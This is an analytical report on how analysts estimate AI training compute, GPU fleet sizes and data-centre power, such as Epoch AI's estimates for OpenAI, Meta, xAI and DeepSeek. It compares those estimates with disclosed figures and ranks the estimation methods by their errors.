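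Utilisation can also be higher than expected. *Thomson* (2026) estimates that training the larger version of Thomson, a model adapted from existing ones, took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given less than half that figure, an error ratio of 0.45. The developer measured utilisation at each stage of training a smaller version and applied the results to the larger one. Measured utilisation reached 85% in one stage, which used long texts. This is so far above the usual range that the measurement may include time when the GPUs were busy but not doing useful arithmetic.

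### Confusing a run with a cluster or a budget

The hardware formula requires the number of chips used in the training run, but companies more often announce the size of a cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s in a cluster of 24,000. At 16,000 GPUs, the reported GPU-hours amount to about 80 days. Assuming that all 24,000 GPUs ran for those 80 days would raise the estimate by half, and assuming Meta's fleet target of 350,000 H100s would make it about 22 times as high.

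Meta later trained a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 GPUs, although it had a cluster of more than 100,000. While Behemoth was still in training, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's size and the amount of training text. An analyst who assumed that Meta had used the whole cluster for the same length of time would have produced an estimate at least three times as high.

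Treating a data centre's capacity as the size of a training run leads to larger errors as data centres grow. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A site that large can train one very large model or run dozens of experiments at once, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a single run.

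An annual budget differs even more from the cost of a single training run. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Epoch AI attributed the rest of OpenAI's $6.8 billion cloud bill to research computing. The figures came from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they included forecasts for the end of the year.

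At $2 an hour, $3 billion buys 1.5 billion H100-hours. If they had all gone into training one model, the run would have used about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing the run in six months would have taken 342,000 H100s, which would have provided about 40% more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet did on average that year, based on the company's power figures.

GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's largest training run of the period. Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges is about 185 million GPU-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. An estimate that treated the training budget as one run would therefore have been about eight times too high, although OpenAI has not confirmed the size of the run.

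Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released over about a year took 9.6% of its $5 billion in research and training compute. The rest went to experiments, data generation and models that OpenAI never released.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending on research and training compute when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those filings with estimates of the cost of the companies' final runs:

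| Company | Annual research and training compute | Estimated share for final runs | Budget ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The last column shows how much an analyst would overestimate the combined cost of all the final runs by using the whole budget. The error for any single model would be larger. The estimated shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, because about 40% of its estimated final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Epoch AI puts between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

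MiniMax has also disclosed the cost of one training stage. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $530,000. That cost is 0.4% of the annual budget.

These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

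### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $1.6 billion

In January 2025 DeepSeek became famous for training a leading model for less than $6 million. The figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which breaks it down as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
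| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid. DeepSeek also said that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis on 31 January, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. The report put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The report called the $6 million figure wrong because it covered only a narrow part of the total cost.

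The $5.6 million was not the cost of developing V3, and DeepSeek had not claimed that it was. The server estimate is 287 times larger because it covers a fleet bought over several years and used for many models, for serving users and for trading. Treating the fleet's cost as the cost of training V3 would be the same mistake as using OpenAI's annual budget for GPT-4.5, but much larger.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, which some people doubted, are consistent with V3's size and its reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. They imply a utilisation of 35%, the same as for Llama 3.1. If DeepSeek had hidden most of the hours, the implied utilisation would have been unrealistically high. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek released the model for download. The token count is harder to verify, and if DeepSeek had understated both the tokens and the hours, this check would not detect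 it.

The fleet estimate has less support. Its cost works out at $32,000 per GPU, close to the $34,000 that SemiAnalysis had estimated for an H100 server, but this shows only that the price was reasonable. Patel and colleagues attributed about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s to DeepSeek and said it had ordered many more H20s, a much slower chip for the Chinese market. The 50,000 GPUs therefore probably amounted to far fewer than 50,000 H100e.

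Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.6% of what a fleet of 50,000 GPUs would provide in a year. If that training made up 10 to 23% of the computing cost of developing V3, as final runs did at the other three companies, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. Spread over five years, $1.6 billion of servers would cost $320 million a year. Work on other models, serving users and trading could account for the difference, but the fleet may also have been smaller than Patel and colleagues estimated. DeepSeek has not confirmed their number.

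Patel and colleagues had suggested that the first paper on R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, omitted the amount of computing used because the figure would have revealed a larger fleet. In September 2025, a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put R1's cost at $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, or about 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. That is small enough to fit on V3's cluster, so it does not support their suggestion. It doesn't contradict their fleet estimate either, because it again covers only one model.

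DeepSeek again published the inputs to the size formula for its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3 and just below the EU threshold. If the factor is anywhere between 5 and 8 instead of exactly 6, the result ranges from 8.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, so the formula can't determine which side of the threshold V4 is on, even when the size of the model and its training text are known exactly.

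### GPT-4 and other unconfirmed models

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It graded nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no number at all. These are some of the others:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Main evidence |
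|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Reported hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Test scores and hardware details |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Training cost and a cloud company's prices |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Test scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Apparently test scores |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Hardware, duration and company statements |
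| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Hardware, duration and company statements |

The developers have not confirmed any of these totals. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports. An early forum estimate was based on a leaked figure of 25,000 A100s and an assumed 90 days at 50% utilisation, which gives about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At roughly one third utilisation, the same calculation gives Epoch AI's lower figure. Both estimates depend on the leaked information being accurate.

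Inflection, another AI developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. It had reported 10²⁵ FLOP for the previous version. If the new model used at least as much as the old one, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI's estimate is at least 16% too low. But Inflection presumably had no access to OpenAI's records, so its comparison may have relied on an outside estimate too.

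Epoch AI treats its GPT-4 estimate more cautiously in its guide than in its list. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, a category Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 31 of the true value 90% of the time. Taken literally, that range runs from about the computation used to train the smallest Llama 3 model to more than was used for Grok-3, though the estimate is probably much more accurate than that.

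The disclosed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too rough to test an estimate of its training computation closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Depending on the assumptions, this implies between 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP ($40 million at $4 an hour, with 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic) and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP ($80 million at $2 an hour, with 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic). Epoch AI's estimate falls well within this range, but so would an estimate half or twice as large.

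The SpaceX prospectus later confirmed that xAI's first cluster had about 100,000 H100s, but it did not disclose how long Grok-3's training run lasted or how many of the GPUs it used. At 40% utilisation, the full cluster would take about 135 days to reach Epoch AI's figure. This is possible because the cluster was running by September 2024 and Grok-3 came out in February 2025, but xAI would have had to use nearly the whole cluster for most of that time or add GPUs during the run. Because the estimate depends on one of these having happened, the label "high-precision" seems too strong.

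Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of four. Its list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the midpoints of its assumed ranges for cluster size and training duration give 2.6 × 10²⁶. Even the smallest cluster and shortest duration, at 40% utilisation, would give 1.2 × 10²⁶. These two higher figures could be overestimates if OpenAI used only part of the cluster. If the listed figure is right, an estimate that treats OpenAI's 2024 training budget as spending on a single run would be 33 times too high, instead of eight times.

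Estimates based on past growth would have been wrong for GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had historically used around 100 times more training compute for each full generation of GPT. Applied to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that trend would put GPT-5 at 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. An estimate based on OpenAI's $3 billion training budget happens to give the same total as the trend, so an analyst could have used one wrong estimate to confirm the other.

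Even a developer's own total may depend on which operations the developer counts. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training text for a smaller one. The smaller model's total could include or exclude the operations used to train the larger one.

### Tests with the answer withheld

There seems to be no published test in which analysts estimated a model's training compute from its cost before seeing the true figure. Researchers have tested some of the other methods on models whose details they knew but left out of the calculation.

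Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training compute from test scores. The method fits a curve between compute and scores for models with known compute, then reads off the compute of an unknown model from its scores. To test it, Epoch AI removed known models from the data and estimated them from the rest:

| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
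| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.68 |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, including a further test in which Epoch AI removed the whole Llama 3 family. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, probably because DeepSeek trained it unusually efficiently, so it scored like a model trained with much more compute. The method should therefore also overestimate the compute used by other efficient developers. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering.

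Other researchers have tried to estimate the size of closed models by sending them questions. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports an average error of about 53% in its parameter estimates for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and this accuracy depends on first getting one of the model's internal dimensions right. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) instead estimates a minimum size from how well a model has memorized famous texts. Neither method estimates how many tokens the developer used, so an analyst would still have to guess that number to calculate the training computation.

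The most accurate results came from measuring electricity inside the machine. An experimenter writing on an internet forum trained small models with 88 different settings on two old Nvidia GPUs, then calibrated an estimator on two thirds of the settings and tested it on the rest. The estimator used readings of power and data traffic, and its median error was 10.4%. When the experimenter designed training runs to make it inaccurate, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. This method requires access to the developer's hardware, which outside analysts don't have.

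## Where the estimates go wrong, and which methods did best

The table compares the main estimates with what companies disclosed, grouped by method. In the last column, "yes" means the estimate was published before the disclosure. "Hindsight" means the calculation or the published comparison came afterwards, so the disclosed figure may have influenced the choice of inputs. "No" means the estimate was based partly on the disclosure.

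| Estimate | Made | Method | Disclosed figure | Grade | Error ratio | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, end of 2022: 6,900 GPUs | After filing | Disclosed power | 17,000 | Filing | 0.40 | Hindsight |
| CoreWeave, end of 2023: 48,000 GPUs | After filing | Disclosed power | 53,000 | Filing | 0.91 | Hindsight |
| CoreWeave, added in 2024: 199,000 GPUs | After filing | Disclosed power | 197,000 | Filing | 1.01 | Hindsight |
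| Three xAI clusters: 89,000, 100,000 and 99,000 GPUs | After filing | Disclosed power | 100,000, 110,000 and 110,000 | Filing | 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90 | Hindsight |
| Nvidia's Hopper sales: 4.3 million | 2026 | Supplier revenue | 4 million | Statement | 1.08 | No |
| Nvidia's Blackwell sales: 2.54 million | 2026 | Supplier revenue | 3 million | Statement | 0.85 | Hindsight |
| Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, fiscal 2024: 21% | 2026 | Supplier revenue | 24%, unnamed customer | Filing | 0.86 | Unclear |
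| Four cloud companies' share of the same revenue: 42% | 2026 | Supplier revenue | 45%, later 50% | Statement | 0.93 and 0.84 | Unclear |
| Meta, end of 2024: 829,000 H100e owned, 562,000 running | 2026 | Supplier revenue | 600,000 | Target | 1.38 or 0.94 | Hindsight |
| Meta, end of 2024: 602,000 H100e bought | Dec 2024 | Omdia's purchase counts | 600,000 | Target | 1.00 | Unclear |
| CoreWeave, average for 2023: 16,000 GPUs | After filing | Cloud spending | 35,000 | Filing | 0.47 | Hindsight |
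| CoreWeave, average for 2024: 137,000 GPUs | After filing | Cloud spending | 151,500 | Filing | 0.90 | Hindsight |
| OpenAI, end of 2024: 506,000 H100e | 2026 | Cloud spending | 384,000, converted from power | Statement | 1.32 | Hindsight |
| OpenAI, end of 2025: 1.64 million H100e | 2026 | Cloud spending | 1.74 million, converted from power | Statement | 0.94 | Hindsight |
| Anthropic's rental from SpaceX: 571,000 GPUs | After filing | Cloud spending | About 325,000, partly estimated | Filing | 1.76 | Hindsight |
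| Google's rental from SpaceX: 420,000 GPUs | After filing | Cloud spending | 110,000 | Filing | 3.8 | Hindsight |
| CoreWeave, added in 2023: 67,000 GPUs | After filing | Capex | 36,000 | Filing | 1.85 | Hindsight |
| CoreWeave, added in 2024: 256,000 GPUs | After filing | Capex | 197,000 | Filing | 1.30 | Hindsight |
| xAI, added in 2024: 141,000 GPUs | After filing | Capex | 167,000, partly estimated | Filing | 0.84 | Hindsight |
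| xAI, added in 2025: 212,000 GPUs | After filing | Capex | 173,000, partly estimated | Filing | 1.23 | Hindsight |
| First cluster at Colossus II: 110,000 GPUs | 2025 | Site observation | 110,000 | Filing | 1.00 | Yes |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips: 2.5 million | Jan 2026 | Site observation | 1.4 million | Statement | 1.8 | Yes |
| Stargate Abilene, April 2026: about 600 MW | Before April 2026 | Site observation | About 300 MW, converted | Statement | 2.0 | Yes |
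| Amazon's Trainium2 chips: 1.375 million | Feb 2025, combined later | Production forecast | 1.4 million | Statement | 0.98 | In part |
| Training compute of Llama 3.1 405B: 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | After statement | Chip-hours | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Statement | 1.16 | Hindsight |

Seven of these ratios are off by a factor of more than 1.5, and five of them are too high. Only the two Trainium2 estimates and the two for single sites clearly preceded a disclosure, at least in part. Two of those four were almost exact and the other two were about twice the disclosed figure, which is a worse record than in the rest of the table.

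### Sold chips that are not yet running

Counting sold chips as running ones makes an estimate too high, and the error is largest when a fleet is growing fast. If every chip waits the same time between sale and first use, and the fleet grows at a steady rate:

running share = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years)

The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that growth rate, if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 76% of sold chips are running, and with a two-quarter lag, 58% are. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, 94% would be running with a one-quarter lag.

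Epoch AI's sales data give similar shares of computing power in operation. It estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI's median shares are between 0.68 and 0.74, so counting everything the companies owned as running would overestimate their operating computing power by 35 to 47%.

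There is little evidence on how long the lag lasts. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of the year. Overheating held up many GB200 racks for months in early 2025, so a model that assumed an ordinary lag would have counted many idle chips as running. But Epoch AI argues that customers will not keep buying chips they cannot install. If a chip maker's sales stay strong for several quarters, its customers probably had no severe recent backlog.

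Applying an average lag to every chip can also overcorrect. Suppose a third of chips start work at once and the rest wait a year, while the fleet triples annually. In that case, 56% of sold chips are running. The average wait is eight months, and applying it to every chip gives an estimate of only 48%.

Published rankings of chip owners can mix counts of chips sold with counts of chips in operation. Epoch AI counts most of the hyperscalers' chips when suppliers book the sale, but it counts most of xAI's when a data centre comes online. This makes xAI look somewhat smaller relative to the hyperscalers than it should.

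### Plans and orders

Estimates that treat an executive's plan as a result are usually too high. Musk expected 300,000 Blackwells to be running in the summer of 2025, about twice as many as xAI had running at the end of the year. Amazon's plan for a million Trainium2s at its Indiana campus by the end of 2025 was 40% too high if Epoch AI's estimate of about 714,000 is right. According to Epoch AI's figures, the campus reached the equivalent of a million Trainium2s around the middle of 2026.

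Orders also describe plans rather than installed chips. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI notes that the racks typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, so 400,000 GPUs should have cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may have covered a larger project or other equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to its site estimates, Abilene reached the computing power of about 400,000 GB200s only on 1 November 2026.

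Chip makers can also miss their plans. Intel forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, each equal to roughly one H100e by its specifications. It then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that it met the forecast. Plans can also be too low, as when Meta's 2025 capex exceeded the range it had announced in January.

### Chips that the count leaves out

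Counting only Nvidia chips gives a total that is too low. By Epoch AI's medians, leaving out AMD would give an error ratio of 0.73 for Meta's fleet at the end of 2024 and 0.80 a year later. Leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves causes a larger error, with ratios of about 0.25 to 0.65. Leased chips probably explain why the capex estimate for xAI was too low in 2024.

Some omissions involve many chips but relatively little computing power. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but Epoch AI thinks most of them were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. It believes the chip families missing from its sales data together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

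### Stale prices

An outdated price can make an estimate too high or too low. The midpoint of Epoch AI's price range for a Hopper falls from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, so dividing 2025 revenue by the 2023 price would undercount the Hoppers by 17%.

Dividing GB200 revenue by the 2025 Hopper price would overcount the GPUs by about 45%, because a GB200 costs more than a Hopper GPU. Treating each of those GPUs as an H100 would still undercount the computing power by 43%, despite the inflated GPU count, because a GB200 is worth 2.53 H100e.

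Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, is one of the few companies whose annual report gives both revenue and units sold. From those figures, Epoch AI calculates that the average price of its main AI chip rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, from about 46,600 yuan to 58,800 yuan. An analyst who assumed that AI chip prices only fall would have overestimated Cambricon's 2025 unit sales by at least 26%.

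### IT power and facility power

Mistaking a site's total power for its IT power makes the estimated chip count too high, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 on Epoch AI's range. The reverse mistake makes it too low. Without better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for other companies. These ratios are for peak load. A yearly average, such as the 1.09 Google reported for 2025, would understate the power a site needs for cooling on a hot day.

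Estimates for Abilene show how easily facility power and IT power get mixed up. In April 2026 a post by Oracle implied that 200 megawatts were operational there, while Epoch AI had assumed 600 since the start of the month. Epoch AI's figure was facility power for four buildings, but Oracle's was apparently IT power, equal to about 300 megawatts for the whole facility. The estimate was twice as high as it should have been, because only two of the four buildings were running. Comparing 600 directly with 200 would make the error look threefold.

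The same confusion seems to have affected the comparison between Abilene and CoreWeave's fleet. Epoch AI used a density of 864 H100e per megawatt, which assumes that Abilene had 590 megawatts of IT power. But 590 megawatts is almost exactly four times the 147 megawatts of facility power that Epoch AI gives for each Abilene building, which suggests that it is facility power too. Epoch AI later logged 421 megawatts for the same computing power, about 510,000 H100e, and that matches the IT power GB200s would need to provide it.

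Using 421 megawatts gives a density of about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. At that density, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support about 1.03 million H100e, 32% more than the estimate of 781,000. The estimate could still be right, because CoreWeave had many Hopper chips, which supply less computing power per megawatt. But the close match between the two sites is no longer evidence for the estimate.

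### Chips diverted to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved some there through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China this way in 2024 and 2025, with a median of 660,000. Nobody has disclosed a total, so this estimate can't go in the table.

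Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One started with the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, about 282,000 H100e in total. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch AI discounted the total for claims that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then scaled it up by assuming that the authorities and journalists had detected 10 to 80% of all smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

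The other calculation multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold, and gave a median of 700,000 chips. Averaging the simulated results from both calculations produced a narrower range than either alone. That narrower range may not be justified, because both calculations rely on the same kind of press investigation and some of the same cases.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips. The agreement is weak evidence for either number, because Epoch took its assumptions about the number of sellers and their sales largely from CNAS.

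Before these chips reached China, analysts would have counted them as belonging to other buyers. Epoch AI assumes that none were in the totals for the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. If so, diversion hardly affects the estimates for Microsoft or Meta. The remaining buyers own roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, or a little over 3 million H100e. The median estimate of diverted computing power would be about a fifth of their supposed holdings, and the upper end nearly half.

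An estimate based on purchases could be far too high for Megaspeed, a small cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The estimate would be about 58% higher than Nvidia's count. The reports raise the possibility that the missing chips went to China, but this is unproven, and some may have been in storage.

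For China, by contrast, counting only legal imports and domestic production gives an underestimate, because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the country had about 1.2 million H100e from those two sources. If the median estimate for smuggling is right, this count has an error ratio of about 0.65.

### Estimates that share inputs

Several of these estimates, including those by Epoch AI and the forum writer, draw on Bloomberg's customer shares, Omdia's counts and Meta's target, so they can agree because they repeat the same mistake. If Microsoft's true share of Nvidia's data centre revenue was 25% instead of 21%, every count that starts from 21% is 16% too low, whatever price the analyst uses, and comparing those counts with each other would not reveal the error.

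Epoch AI's datasets also depend on one another. Epoch AI uses its ownership data to guess which chips are in a data centre, but its ownership figures for xAI, and partly for Amazon, come from its data centre estimates. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the ownership data that doesn't depend on those estimates.

Epoch AI's model for estimating power from cooling equipment gave results between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but Epoch AI had tuned the model using some of those values, and the errors were larger before the tuning. Misidentifying the equipment can also make the estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

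The changelogs show how far some figures moved without any change in the date they described:

| Figure | Earlier | Revised | Revised ÷ earlier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 0.56 | Amazon's disclosure |
| Computing power of Google's TPUs | Not given | 36% higher | 1.36 | Expert feedback |
| World's AI computing power, end of 2025 | About 21 million H100e | About 20 million | 0.95 | Double-counting of Oracle's chips |
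| Meta's Prometheus cluster at full size | 1.2 million H100e | 1.0 million | 0.83 | Expert feedback on which buildings hold AI chips |
| Abilene, April 2026 | About 600 MW | About 300 MW | 0.50 | Oracle's post |
| Abilene, late October 2026 | 509,000 H100e | 764,000 | 1.50 | Not given |
| Huawei's Wuhu site, November 2026 | 97,000 H100e | 53,000 | 0.55 | Different mix of chips |

Five of the seven figures moved by more than a third, but these are among the larger revisions, so a typical figure moves less. The world total was much more stable than the figures for single sites or chip types. The TPU revision is more worrying because it followed only conversations with experts. Dividing the current median for Google's TPUs by 1.36 gives 2.7 million H100e, which is below Epoch AI's current 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

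A figure can also stay the same for a bad reason. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a bug had made its code use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Correcting the bug pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's own total, so Epoch raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same count as before.

Changelogs don't record some of the differences between estimates. Epoch AI describes xAI's 550,000 H100e as around 3% of Nvidia's sales since 2022, which implies total sales of about 18 million H100e. In later documentation, Epoch AI puts the total at "over 13 million", which fits much better with a world total of 20 million that includes nearly 4 million from TPUs. If Microsoft's share is 21%, the lower figure would give it about 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, instead of 3.8 million.

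### Ranking the methods

The ranking is based on each method's median error factor. The error factor is the ratio itself or, for ratios below 1, its inverse, so a ratio of 0.5 becomes an error factor of 2. The ranking excludes Omdia's count, the production forecast and the training estimate because each is the only case of its kind.

| Rank by observed error | Method | Cases | Median error factor | Worst |
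|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosed power | 6, from two companies | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Supplier revenue | 6 | 1.12–1.17 | 1.38 |
| 3 | Capex alone | 4, from two companies | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| 4 | Cloud spending | 6 | 1.54 | 3.8 |
| 5 | Site observation | 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

This order is a poor guide to which method to use because it rests on so few cases. Site observation comes last partly because it had the hardest tests, since all three of its estimates preceded the disclosure, while nearly all the others benefited from hindsight. It was also very accurate about what a single building could hold. Its large errors came from judging when buildings at Abilene had started operating and from guessing how many Trainium2s Amazon had elsewhere.

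Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Adding up sites to get a company's total is much harder, because Epoch's data covers only an estimated 46% (range 30 to 79%) of the AI computing power running worldwide.

Capex-based estimates rank too high because the only companies tested were CoreWeave and xAI, which put most of their money into AI equipment. Epoch AI's cost model uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. For GB200s, that is about $54,000 per GPU for servers and networks, or $79,000 with construction. An analyst who divided a hyperscaler's capex by $54,000 would overestimate its GPU count by 46%, even if the company had spent nothing on ordinary servers or warehouses.

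The result for cloud spending depends heavily on SpaceX's two expensive contracts. Without them, the median error factor falls from 1.54 to 1.22, slightly better than the factor for capex. Press reports of Anthropic's bills were within about 10% of the figures in the prospectus, so the main difficulty is knowing the price per chip, not the size of the bill.

Supplier revenue has the best record among the finance-based methods, but most of its cases test only part of the calculation. Two concern Nvidia's total sales and three concern customers' shares of revenue. Only the Meta case tests a complete estimate of one company's fleet, and it compares that estimate with a target.

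For a new estimate, it makes sense to start with disclosed power where it exists and to use site observation for a single known site. Supplier revenue is the best starting point for a whole company, followed by cloud spending if the analyst knows the type of contract the developer signed. Capex is most useful for checking whether the estimated computing power is affordable.

Disclosed power ranks first, but it is hardly an outside estimate. The company has already revealed the size of its fleet in megawatts, and the analyst only has to convert the unit. In all six cases, the power figure came from the same filing as the chip count. The results for disclosed power therefore don't show how well analysts can estimate a fleet from financial data. For that purpose, supplier revenue should rank first.

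But the conversion can still produce large errors. At Huawei's Wuhu site, Epoch AI changed its power estimate by 1%, from 199 to 197 megawatts, yet cut its estimate of computing power by 45% after revising which chips were there. The 2022 figure for CoreWeave was too low by a factor of 2.5 for a similar reason. The method is also useful because OpenAI, Microsoft and CoreWeave have all published recent power figures without matching chip counts. Outsiders can check a power figure against cooling equipment, substations and permits, whereas prices in private contracts usually stay secret.
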